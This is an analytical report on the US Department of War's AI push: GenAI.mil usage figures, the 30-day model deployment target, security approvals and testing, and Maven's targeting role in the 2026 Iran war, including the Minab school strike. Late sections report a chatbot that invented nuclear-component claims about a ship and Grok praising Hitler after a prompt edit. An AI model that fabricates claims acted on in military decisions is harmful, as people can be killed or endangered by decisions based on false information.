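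Of the seven projects, GenAI.mil has produced the most. It opened on 9 December 2025, a month before Hegseth signed the strategy, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, a team in Michael's office, led the work. Staff can chat with Gemini or have it find relevant passages in documents and answer from those. It can also check its answers against Google Search. The Department said that the search feature "dramatically reduces" hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), but did not say by how much.

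The launch was hasty. A message reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on computers across the Department, and at least one senior Army official and others in that official's office wondered whether hackers had sent it, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which draws on DefenseScoop's reporting. The Department of War later recounted that posters and an email from Hegseth reassured people that the tool was genuine. Hegseth also told staff that he expected them all to log in, learn the tool and start using it immediately.

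Other models took longer to arrive. In January Hegseth promised Grok by the end of that month, and a few weeks later the Department announced a partnership with OpenAI (Department of War, *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*). Grok and ChatGPT both joined the site on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), which made Grok seven months late. For ChatGPT, at least, part of the delay was for "months of security testing" (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

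The military version of ChatGPT keeps users' data inside the Department's environment, and OpenAI does not train its models on that data. Grok lets users choose between quick answers and longer reasoning. The Department suggested that buyers use Grok for market research and that logisticians use it to manage supplies. Claude is not included because of Anthropic's dispute with the Department.

On 26 June the CDAO also moved GAMECHANGER, an older search engine for the Department's own policies, from the War Data Platform to GenAI.mil. Hegseth wanted the site to serve every level of classification, but it did not yet do so. In September James Mazol, Michael's deputy, still spoke of secret and top-secret networks as a future step, although the Department had by then cleared eight companies to supply AI for its most classified networks.

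### How many people use it?

The most widely repeated figures come from Michael, who said at the Hudson Institute that 80,000 of the Department's 3.5 million people had been using AI in December 2025, and that 1.5 million were using it "every day" six months later. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) and articles in other outlets reported them.

Mazol gave a different account in September, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026). He dated the 80,000 users to the start of Trump's second term, almost a year earlier than Michael had, and said they were using tools that the Air Force's research laboratory and others had built in-house. He also said that 1.7 million people "have used" GenAI.mil, while about 500,000 seemed to use AI "pretty much every day". Unless daily use collapsed over the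 summer, Michael's 1.5 million was probably the number of people who had ever tried the site. Half a million regular users is still substantial, but it is about a sixth of the workforce, whereas Michael's figure would be close to half.

The Department of War's count of prompts, or requests to a model, also suggests light use. In June the department reported that more than 1.6 million people had sent "tens of millions" of prompts in the site's first six months. If the total was 50 million, the average user sent about 31 prompts, or a little more than one a week. If half a million people had sent one prompt every working day, the total would have been over 60 million. Either daily use was much rarer in the early months, or many of the regular users send very few prompts.

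Most of the growth in GenAI.mil's users came too early for the strategy to have caused it. Guo and Gil, two podcast hosts who interviewed Michael in January, wrote that the site had attracted over a million unique users in its first 30 days. Those 30 days ended on 8 January, the day before Hegseth signed the strategy. Growth was slower after that. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop in early February that the count was 1.1 million, and the total was almost 1.7 million at the start of July, according to Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. The Department still put the total at 1.7 million at the end of August.

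In the same week that Mazol gave a total of 1.7 million users, a top official said that more than two million people had used the site in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). These figures conflict because a weekly count cannot be higher than the number of people who have ever used the site. Mazol may have repeated an old total after ChatGPT and Grok brought in newcomers, or the weekly number may count something else, such as log-ins. Outsiders cannot compare the figures properly until the Department defines a "user".

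### A report in five hours instead of 200

Michael's best example of the benefits was a yearly report to Congress. He said staff could load all the papers into GenAI.mil and have it draft the report in five hours, instead of spending 200 hours on it themselves. But he was describing what enthusiastic employees say, and he did not name a specific report or say how the hours were measured.

The number of reports that Congress requires from the Department rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to GAO figures cited by Fortune (2026). If the Department had to write 1,400 reports every year and AI saved 195 hours on each, the total saving would be 273,000 hours a year, or the work of about 130 full-time employees. That would be worth having, but it is small for an organization of three million people, and the estimate assumes that every report goes as well as Michael's example.

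It is unclear whether Michael's five hours cover more than a first draft. Much of the work on such a report is collecting figures from other offices, arguing about which ones are right, and getting approval from lawyers and senior officials. If the five hours cover only the draft, the rest of that work remains, and someone also has to check the draft against the sources. If checking and approval took another 60 hours, the total would be 65 hours, or about a third of 200 rather than a fortieth.

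The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* argues that the risk is fairly low in this kind of work, since a human reviewer can catch a misquoted statistic. That is true if the reviewer has time to check, but an office may be tempted to cut that time. A reviewer who did not help collect the numbers may also be less likely to notice a wrong one. If the mistake gets through, members of Congress may rely on it when they decide on a program's budget. The article also notes that the Pentagon has disclosed no error rates or other assessment of the quality of GenAI.mil's output.

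The only public evidence on the quality of GenAI.mil's output seems to be an anecdote. Jacob Glassman, a Pentagon science official, asked a short-staffed team to use it to write a report to Congress. About a week later they told him the report was the best they had written in five years, according to DefenseScoop (2026). It may well have been good, since current models are strong at summarizing documents and an understaffed team might otherwise have produced something poor. But the team was judging its own work, Glassman did not say which report it was, and nobody has described how Congress received it.

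When his interviewer asked about hallucinations, Michael answered that there are risks in everything and that GenAI.mil has clear policies and guardrails. He compared it to a web browser, which staff can also misuse. The comparison works for forbidden searches but not for false statements, because a browser does not generate text. Michael also said that about 50,000 people had taken an hour-long training course with Google and that others were on a waiting list. That was roughly one in 30 of the users he had just counted.

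### Why the number of users is a poor measure

Hegseth wants both use and mission impact measured, but user counts cover only use, and not very well. They show that staff can find the site and have some reason to open it, but the early numbers partly reflect Hegseth's order that everyone do so. A count of everyone who has ever logged in also cannot fall, even if most of them stop using the site. And an employee who spends an hour correcting a bad draft counts the same as one who saves an hour by using the tool.

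To measure impact, the Department would need a comparison. It could give a new tool to half of its contracting offices a few months before the other half, then check whether the first group awarded contracts sooner and made fewer mistakes. For a supply unit, the measure might be how many days a broken aircraft waits for parts. Such tests are inexpensive, and they are easier for the Department because it has many offices doing similar work. The case studies that Michael's office collects and circulates help staff find uses for the tool, but they can't replace these tests because people are more likely to write up a success than a failure.

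More use also takes more computing power. In September Stanley said that AI was "getting put into everything" and that this scared him, mainly because there was not enough computing capacity. He wanted the Department to choose models of the right size for each task. Using a frontier model to write a routine email counts as a success if the measure is the number of users, but by Stanley's standard it probably wastes computing power. Michael is also worried about capacity, and the Pentagon has asked for close to $30 billion in fiscal year 2027 for the AI Arsenal, its plan to expand computing capacity.

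### Enterprise Agents

GenAI.mil users have also built AI agents. DefenseScoop reported more than 100,000 in June, while the Department said there were "hundreds of thousands" that month. Most are presumably simple, such as a saved set of instructions for formatting a certain kind of memo.

Enterprise Agents, a separate project, should handle more demanding cases, such as an agent that moves a purchase through several offices and changes their records. The "playbook" that Hegseth asked for would have to settle who approves such an agent, which data it may access and who is responsible for its mistakes. Another problem is what to do with an agent when its builder leaves. Military staff change posts every few years, so the Department could soon have thousands of agents that nobody maintains.

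At the same September event, Stanley said the Department was looking at how to change its approach to integrating agents and mapping the work they would do, so the playbook seems to have been unfinished eight months after the strategy came out.

### The classification pilot

In October, Deputy Secretary Feinberg ordered a pilot program in which AI will help manage the classification of sensitive information, according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). The pilot follows the same idea of rebuilding a process around AI as the seven projects, though it is not one of them.

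The pilot concerns original classification, the first decision that information needs protection and at what level. Only designated officials may make this decision, and the Department has hundreds of them. In an August notice to industry, the Air Force complained that these officials work with outdated programs, make many errors and often classify too much, and it mentioned a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Feinberg gave the Department six months to start a small trial of ACME, a set of AI-aided tools developed by the Air Force. If the trial succeeds, ACME is to become the single authoritative record of all the Department's original classification decisions.

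There is a good case for trying it, because needless secrecy keeps information from allies and other parts of the military, which Hegseth's data rules are also supposed to prevent. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Lawrence that Feinberg was right about over-classification and that most of the information is probably not very sensitive. But he also warned that AI could make mistakes faster than people do, and that an enemy might piece together a secret from many documents that are harmless on their own. An official or program that reviews one page at a time can easily miss this risk.

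Releasing a secret is a worse error than over-classifying a page, because the Department can release the page later but cannot take back a secret that a foreign government has read. If ACME one day worked through the whole backlog, an error rate of 1 percent would leave 1.4 million pages wrongly marked. Human reviewers might do worse, so the trial should compare them with ACME on the same documents and count each kind of error separately. The Pentagon did not immediately tell reporters which AI models it would use.

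### Did the projects miss their July deadline?

The first demonstrations were due by 9 July. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Department had missed the deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status.

The second claim is too sweeping. The Department announced Agent Network two weeks before the deadline, and officials have talked about GenAI.mil all year. The first claim is hard to check because Hegseth did not require the Department to hold the demonstrations in public, though he wanted the units that will eventually use the systems to take part. GenAI.mil was in daily use months before July, so it hardly needed a demonstration. Crucible 2 was scheduled for late June, with special operations commands among the organizers. If it took place as planned, Swarm Forge probably met the deadline too.

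For Agent Network the evidence points the other way, since the project was announcing its contractors on 25 June and had very little time left to show commanders a working system. Kane and Chaudhry make a stronger point about the purpose of the demonstrations, which were supposed to prove that the strategy produces useful systems rather than just distributing software faster. The Department has not given the public that proof. Its main news about the seven projects since August has been the new models on GenAI.mil and the number of people using them. The monthly progress reports to Feinberg and Michael should show which projects were on time, but they are not public.

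## How are new AI models supposed to reach the military within 30 days?

Hegseth justified the 30-day target by writing that the Department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He told the CDAO to set up a delivery schedule with AI companies and made the target "a primary procurement criterion" for future purchases. President Trump repeated the target in a June 2026 memorandum. According to WashingtonExec (2026), Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar, called the 30-day target "an extraordinary pace" for a department that had spent years building its testing rules.

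Hegseth did not say how many people must have the new model by day 30, or on which network. The CDAO could put a model on the unclassified GenAI.mil site after four weeks and claim to have met the deadline, even if intelligence analysts on a top-secret network waited another year. The buying criterion mainly affects companies, giving them a reason to prepare the government version before they release the public one, since a company that delivers quickly might beat a rival with a slightly better model. But much of the delay comes from the government's own procedures, which suppliers cannot speed up.

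### From public release to a soldier's screen

The Department needs a contract with a company before it can use the company's new model. The CDAO's fastest flexible contracts take 45 days, according to Stanley's written testimony in May, but at the hearing itself he said "as little as six days", according to Rev's transcript, *Military Innovation Hearing*. If a contract takes 45 days, the Department will miss the 30-day deadline, so the target is realistic mainly for companies that already have one. This makes the agreements of 1 May useful. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, agreed to supply AI for classified networks, although some were still settling the details, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported.

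The model must then be hosted in a cloud that the Department trusts with its data. Gemini, for example, is cleared for sensitive unclassified data, a clearance known as "Impact Level 5" (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). There seems to be no public figure for how long this step takes, but it can save a lot of work later. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study of software approvals from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, estimates that software built for a government-approved platform may automatically meet more than 80 percent of the security requirements.

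The authorization to operate comes next and is often the slowest step. Staff decide how sensitive the system's data is, then choose from a government catalog of more than 1,000 security controls, such as encryption or limits on who can log in. Several hundred usually apply. Engineers put the controls in place and an assessor checks them. Finally, a senior "authorizing official" decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

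Carroll looked for official data on how long this takes and found none. The estimates vary widely:

- Courtney writes that all three services routinely need three to six months or longer.
- Stanley has said that an authorization can take as long as two years, by which time the models are out of date, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*.
- FedTech (2025) cites a guide by a technology working group that puts a first authorization at six months to three years, sometimes at a cost of more than $1.5 million.
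- A cybersecurity firm that surveyed 20 of its projects found that some took up to 36 months, as Carroll reports.

These figures are not fully comparable, because a program manager may start counting when the contract begins, while an authorizing official counts from the day a complete file arrives. Even the shortest estimate is about three times Hegseth's limit.

Projects spend much of the time waiting and searching for information. The Air Force alone has had more than two dozen authorizing officials, and no public directory shows which one is responsible for what. One Defense Innovation Unit program faced a backlog of over a year. In the firm's survey, more than half of the projects lost time getting access to the websites with the necessary forms. Authorizing officials also have little reason to hurry, because they answer for a security breach but not for a late delivery. Hegseth has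 good reason to call this process a barrier, and the Department could cut much of the delay without making any system less secure.

The CDAO is testing AI agents that could write some of the paperwork. This would help, but it wouldn't shorten the queue of files waiting for an official, and might lengthen it if files arrived faster. Owen West, who leads the Defense Innovation Unit, told the May hearing that his unit would offer companies a package that includes help with authorization, secure rooms and probably test ranges. For a small company that does not know whom to ask, this package would be more useful than the agents.

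For a company whose earlier model the Department already uses, most of this work is done. The new model may still need a fresh review if it counts as a "significant" change, a term Carroll found the rules do not define precisely. If GenAI.mil staff can treat a new version of Gemini as a routine update, 30 days is feasible. Courtney proposes something similar, with officials authorizing the GenAI.mil platform as a whole instead of each model on it. The drawback is that a new model can behave quite differently from the old one even if the software around it stays the same.

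Security approval does not show that a model gives good answers, so the Department also has rules for testing performance. Its AI manual requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. Otherwise a model might do well on questions that were in its training data. No source gives the usual length of these tests. Hegseth wants to remove obstacles to testing, but he does not say which tests the Department can skip.

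Putting new models on classified networks takes more work. In February, Breaking Defense (2026) called approval for secret and top-secret data "a much higher hurdle", and Stanley told the House hearing in May that these networks needed "more bespoke engineering". A system that will hold raw intelligence may also need a separate authorization under the rules of the Director of National Intelligence, who is outside the Department.

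Someone then has to connect the model to the tools that troops use. An approval for the Army's office network does not cover a computer in a vehicle at the front, so the Army must assess that use separately. According to GovCon Wire, Stanley wants to deliver new AI capabilities in a few months, which is longer than 30 days but much faster than the two to three years some once took.

Training comes last, and in practice it does not hold anything up, since few of GenAI.mil's users have taken a course.

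### Why do offices repeat each other's work?

To save time, Hegseth wants "rapid ATO reciprocity", in which one office accepts another's security approval instead of starting again. In an earlier memo, the Department of Defense noted that its policy already presumed this, but that components often did not even look at each other's evidence. The department tried again with new guidance in May 2024. John Sherman, then the Chief Information Officer, said the aim was to avoid having to "check everyone's homework", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon issues new guidance to address industry gripes about ATO process* (2024).

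Carroll explains why this keeps failing. Officials ask for different controls and forms, even for similar systems. They cannot search each other's files, and sometimes don't know that a usable approval exists. An official who does find one gains little by relying on it, and would be held responsible if something went wrong.

Some repetition is also justified, because an authorization covers the software together with the people who use it and the job they do. A model might be safe enough to draft memos but could do damage if an Army depot let it order ammunition. The second office should be able to reuse the evidence about the software and check only what is new, such as who can approve an order.

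The problem extends to performance tests. Courtney gives the example of an AI system that predicts when aircraft engines need maintenance. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, its testers would not even have to read the Air Force's test results. In the annual defense act of December 2025, Congress ordered a team to develop common standards for assessing models, but the team's framework is not due until June 2027, almost a year and a half after Hegseth signed the strategy.

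### What can the Barrier Removal Board waive?

When a rule gets in the way, project teams can turn to the Barrier Removal Board, which is under Michael. The Board may waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning those not set by law, and can refer other problems to higher officials for a quick decision.

The Department has published no list of what this covers, but the wording of the strategy and the origin of the main rules suggest the following:

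| Requirement | Where it comes from | Can the Board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| An office's own security forms and extra controls | Department rules | Yes |
| Independent test data for AI models | Department testing manual | Yes |
| Extra steps in contracting and hiring | Department rules | Yes, if no law requires them |
| Government-wide purchasing rules | Federal Acquisition Regulation | Unclear, since Hegseth does not control them alone |
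| An information security program, with government officials accepting the risk | Federal Information Security Modernization Act | No |
| Operational testing of major programs | Title 10 of the US Code | No |
| A policy on AI security | Defense act of December 2025 | No |
| Approval for systems with certain intelligence data | Director of National Intelligence | No, since the Director is outside the Department |

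The Board can therefore simplify an authorization but probably can't eliminate it. For example, it could let a project skip one command's 200-page template, but a government official would still have to accept the security risk. The Board has more freedom over performance testing because the Department itself set many of the detailed rules for AI.

None of the Board's decisions appears to be public. Kane and Chaudhry credit it with starting to clear away rules that were "long overdue for removal", but they do not name any waivers. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the Board has mostly removed pointless forms or important tests.

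Tillipman noticed that Hegseth does not mention compensating controls, which are safeguards that replace a waived rule. For example, if the Board waived a pre-deployment test, it could limit the model to 200 users at first and have someone read the logs every day. A condition like this takes little time, so the Board should probably attach one to every waiver of a safety or security rule.

Courtney objects that the Board only reacts to problems one at a time. He would rather have three standing approval routes. Low-risk office tools would get an automated check within 72 hours, and systems that support a mission, such as logistics software, would get a 15-day review. Weapons and targeting systems would still go through the full process. This seems better than relying on waivers, because the first two routes fit within 30 days and the third is not expected to. The Department would have to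 choose a route for each use rather than each model, since the same frontier model could both write a travel request and rank targets.

### The September software guidance

Kirsten Davies, the Department's Chief Information Officer, has made a more permanent change by rewriting the standing rules. Her instruction, the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), took effect on 8 September and covers most of the Department's software, including commercial products.

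Davies tells software teams to produce standard evidence that other programs can read automatically, including a list of the software's components, a record of how engineers built it and security scan results. Authorizing officials "will accept" this evidence to grant reciprocity. This wording is firmer than the older presumption, though the passage sets no deadline for officials.

The evidence will also be more useful for ordinary software than for frontier models. A component list can show that a program contains a faulty piece of code, but not that a model gives bad advice about fuel supplies. In Carroll's illustrative case about a drone swarm, the security assessor wants documents that the developers cannot produce because of how an AI model works.

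Davies also wants teams to treat testing and security checks as "continuous activities, not final gates". Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that components must still verify that an AI system performs well enough before deploying it, and must keep monitoring it afterwards. Government testers must also run their own periodic cyber tests, because automated checks are not enough. Developers who use AI to write code must treat that code as unverified, and a person must approve any change that affects security or safety.

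The instruction does not cover software that the Department pays for from its research and prototype budgets until that software moves into a regular purchase or operational use. Some work under the pace-setting projects could fall into this gap. Giving experiments more freedom makes sense, but if troops are meant to use prototypes in the field, officials may find it hard to say when the experiment has ended.

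### Can testing keep pace?

Kane and Chaudhry doubt that the department can meet the 30-day deadline. Testers could approve older, single-purpose AI once because it stayed the same, but companies keep replacing frontier models. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a 2025 benchmark on which models made up answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Those results are too old to describe current models. The argument still holds if reliability varies between tasks, because a model that summarizes reports well might be poor at checking a supply plan.

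A company can also change how a model behaves without releasing a new one. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, pointed to Grok, which praised Adolf Hitler after xAI edited its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. If the Department tested models only when they came out, it would miss a change like that. If it runs its own copy of a model, it could, unlike ordinary customers, hold back updates until it had checked them, but each delay would make the 30-day target harder to meet.

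If five companies each released four models a year and the Department used every model for ten kinds of work, it would have 200 combinations to test each year. Computers can run many of the tests, but people still have to write good ones, update them and decide what score is high enough for a given job. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Department went from one frontier AI supplier on its most highly classified networks to eight in May without a matching increase in evaluation staff or infrastructure.

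In May 2025 Hegseth had also ordered the department's most independent testers, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to cut their staff of 94 by about half. The office oversees tests of whether weapons and other major systems work in realistic conditions, and reports on them independently. It would not have checked every chatbot update anyway, so the cut matters less for GenAI.mil than for targeting software or drone swarms. In her September instruction, Davies gave the office some of the new work, including adapting test methods to constantly changing software, though it now has far fewer people to do it.

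GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found in April that the Department did not systematically collect lessons from buying AI, such as which testing requirements to put in contracts. If one office writes a good test for a model, other offices may therefore never learn of it. The Department agreed to change its policy.

Hegseth answers the general worry by arguing that use in the field is a form of testing. In the strategy, he calls for putting AI in operators' hands, collecting feedback "within days not years" and updating the software faster than an enemy can adapt. Stanley told Congress that no private company can match the military's ability to test systems "in live environments." They have a point, since a laboratory test cannot anticipate everything a supply sergeant will ask. GenAI.mil also produces a lot of material to learn from. Michael told the House hearing that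 users had sent more than 69 million prompts in its first five months.

Correcting models through user feedback works when users can spot a mistake and undo it. If a model puts the wrong form number in a memo, someone will probably notice and can fix it in a minute. Feedback works badly for errors that are rare or look plausible. An analyst who receives a convincing but false summary of an intercepted message may never discover the error, and so never report it. A spy who finds a way to extract secrets from a model won't report the flaw. If software misidentifies a target, people may die before anyone reports the mistake.

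A staged release would keep most of the speed. The Department could run a new model through automatic tests in the first week, give it to a few hundred trained users in the second, and expand access if they found no serious problems. It would keep the old model ready in case the new one did worse. This could fit within 30 days for office work but probably not for targeting, and Hegseth sets the same deadline for both.

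### Has any model met the target?

No public record shows that a new model has reached the military within 30 days. ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil more than six months after the Department announced that it would be added, and the launch did not include direct access to GPT-5.6 Terra, which OpenAI considered its latest frontier model. A person familiar with the company's work told DefenseScoop that staff would get direct access "soon".

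ChatGPT's first arrival is a somewhat unfair test of the 30-day target, because the Department had to approve a new product as well as a model. Later versions should be faster now that the contract, the cloud and the security approval are in place. GPT-5.6 Terra would be a better test, but the date it reached GenAI.mil does not appear to be public. Gemini has been on the site longest and would be the most likely model to have met the target, but the Department has not published release and deployment dates for its updates.

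## What did the use of AI in the 2026 war with Iran show?

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, 50 days after Hegseth signed the strategy. US commanders relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for combining intelligence and managing targets. The campaign is the closest thing so far to a wartime test of Hegseth's belief in speed, though Maven is much older than his strategy.

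### From a sensor to a strike

Project Maven began in 2017, and Palantir became its main industry partner after Google left. The Maven Smart System is now the project's best-known product. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, collects what is public about how it works. Going by that guide and the Pentagon's demonstrations, a strike takes roughly these steps:

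1. Maven gathers data from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 sources by 2024.
2. Computer-vision models, which recognize objects in images, put a yellow box around anything that might be a target.
3. An analyst reviews the label and confirms or rejects it.
4. Maven ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could hit the target, for example by distance, fuel and time to strike.
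5. A user picks one and orders the strike.
6. Drones or satellites film the result, which the user sees on the same screen.

People therefore decide whether something is a target and whether to attack it. The demonstrations do not show how long they usually spend on each decision. A fixed site such as a naval base may instead come from an intelligence database, where its entry can be years old, and Maven's ranking then depends on the accuracy of that entry.

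Language models were added to Maven later. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks, and Claude was still the language model inside Maven when the war began, although the Department was cutting ties with Anthropic over contract terms. A former Maven technology chief has said such models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, find patterns across thousands of detections and develop possible courses of action. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps identify points of interest. Defense One (2026) describes it as one part of a larger system, so it is misleading to say that a chatbot chose the targets.

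The best public evidence that Maven saves work comes from exercises by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2023 and 2024. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that a targeting team of about 20 people matched one from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000. An exercise is easier than a war, but that probably doesn't account for a hundredfold difference. The evidence for language models is weaker. An anonymous official told the author Katrina Manson that they make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, and CSIS repeats both numbers without supporting measurements.

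There is less evidence on accuracy. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather. The software has improved a great deal since then, but no newer figures appear to be public.

### How many targets, and how long for each?

The US military struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, according to a Washington Post story that The News reprinted as *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). Some later articles turned this into a claim about what the AI produced; The Decoder wrote that Maven with Claude had suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But the Post's sources said only that planners had used Maven to identify "hundreds" of targets before the war, with coordinates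 and an order of priority, according to a summary by Russia's state news agency, TASS, *US uses AI to identify targets in preparation for operation against Iran*.

Many of the targets were probably on older lists. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on 2 March that the United States had spent months, and in some cases years, planning against these targets (Human Rights Watch, 2026). It is unknown how many of the 1,000 targets the military would have missed without AI.

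The other widely quoted number is the White House's count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, reported in Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, explains that a count of targets can't be converted into a count of strikes, because several strikes can hit one target and one strike can release several bombs. The White House count also excludes Israel's attacks. Officials said the United States and Israel had together hit over 15,000 targets by day 14, and CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* attributes more than half of them to Israel.

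The US figures are at least consistent with each other. The total of 13,000 targets over 38 days averages about 342 a day, which is within the range of 300 to 500 a day that Small Wars Journal reported from CSIS's data for the period after the opening day.

A rate of 1,000 targets a day averages one every 86 seconds, but the time available to judge each target depends on how many people reviewed them and when they started. One person reviewing them all on the day itself would have had 86 seconds for each. With a team of 20 on duty around the clock, as in the Army's exercises, each reviewer would have had 29 minutes per target. With 100, each would have had 2.4 hours. Reviewers who started weeks before the war would have had much longer.

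The Department does not appear to have published the information outsiders would need to work out the real review time: how many people reviewed targets, how many hours they spent, when someone last checked each target, and how many targets were added after the war began. Nor does it appear to have published the share of targets that reviewers rejected, which would help because a long review is worth little if reviewers approve nearly everything.

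The best available clue is a Bloomberg investigation, which Torpey (2026) summarized in September in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. Officials told Bloomberg that work on target lists had taken minutes instead of the hours it once took, and that the pace of the first day left less time for additional confirmations.

### The strike on the school in Minab

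At about 10:45 on the first morning of the war, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Early reports based on Iranian statements put the death toll as high as 175. Amnesty International (2026) first put the toll at 168, then lowered it to 156, including more than 120 children, when it updated its investigation, *USA/Iran*. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. The exact toll is still uncertain because Iran had shut down the internet and neither Amnesty nor Human Rights Watch could interview witnesses directly. Amnesty found that boys and girls both attended the school, on separate floors, though many articles call it a girls' school.

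The school building had once been part of the neighboring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Human Rights Watch used satellite images to establish that new walls and a separate street entrance had cut it off from the base by September 2016, and that it had a marked soccer pitch by August 2017. Guided weapons had hit individual buildings across the compound, which makes it unlikely that a stray missile hit the school. Human Rights Watch found no evidence of military use of the school and called for a war crimes investigation. Amnesty concluded that the United States had broken international humanitarian law by failing to take all feasible precautions. It also criticized Iran for having a school beside a military base.

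On 17 September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US strike was a war crime, according to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). Torpey quotes the mission as saying that the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence".

The US government has not accepted responsibility for the strike on the school. In March President Trump said he thought Iran had done it, while Hegseth said the matter was under investigation and that "we never target civilians" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Yet the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit, a US official told the Associated Press (2026). By 5 March an initial internal inquiry had found US forces likely responsible, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart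 and Ali, 2026). Democratic senators demanded the findings in July.

*Hegseth Advisers Plan to Withhold Report on US Strike* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reported in October that the Pentagon would not release its report until after the midterm elections. According to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), the Pentagon still had not released it more than three weeks after the vote.

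### Did AI cause the mistake?

The false information predated the AI tools. Central Command officers set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a New York Times report that Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) summarizes. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.

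People can make this kind of mistake without AI. Semafor's sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed human error. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, one that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and one that killed ten civilians in 2021 after the military misidentified them.

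Bloomberg's later account suggests that AI may have played a part. Officials involved in the Pentagon's review said that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven. Those staff expected it to flag old records and contradictions, though it is not clear why. Planners entered the Minab site along with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

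The two accounts are compatible. A paper list drawn from the same database would have contained the same error, but officers might have been less likely to assume that a computer had already checked the list. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI can speed up these errors if it simply copies existing military tasks.

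The Department had also lost most of the people whose job was to challenge such assumptions, which probably mattered at least as much as the software. Its teams for reducing civilian harm had shrunk by about 90 percent in recent years, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and no one on any of the teams reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched.

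Several facts that would help determine how much AI was to blame are not public. Nobody outside the investigation knows whether Claude processed the Minab record, whether a computer-vision model examined a recent picture of the site, or whether Maven displayed the age of the data. The Department also has not said who approved the target.

AI might also have prevented the strike. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps, and a program that compared old database entries with recent images could have detected a playground on a supposed naval base. After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have reportedly caught some anomalies. Lewis said militaries don't get tools to prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

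Torpey also recounts an episode in which a special operations analyst used a chatbot that falsely reported nuclear weapon components on a Chinese-flagged ship bound for Iran, and US forces nearly boarded the ship. The chatbot made the claim up, so better databases would not necessarily have helped. The analyst needed to trace the claim to a source before anyone acted on it.

### What does the campaign say about the strategy?

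Hegseth's strategy deserves little credit for Maven's performance and little direct blame for Minab. Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran* reports, citing the Post's sources, that most of the military had come to use Maven with Claude every day in the year before the war. The strategy's pace-setting projects did not have to demonstrate anything until July. The cuts to the civilian-harm teams had begun before the strategy was issued.

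The war affected the Department's plans for Maven. On 9 March, the tenth day of fighting, Deputy Secretary Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget. The order also moved its oversight to the CDAO. Feinberg made this decision before the military had finished investigating Minab. The Department then requested $2.3 billion for fiscal year 2027 for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network.

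There is some evidence that speed helped. By day 14, Iranian launches had reportedly fallen by as much as 95 percent, which CSIS attributed to attacks on launchers, stockpiles and command posts. A mobile launcher may move within hours, so finding it quickly is very useful. But Israel did much of the bombing, and Iran may have been saving its missiles, so Maven's contribution is hard to isolate.

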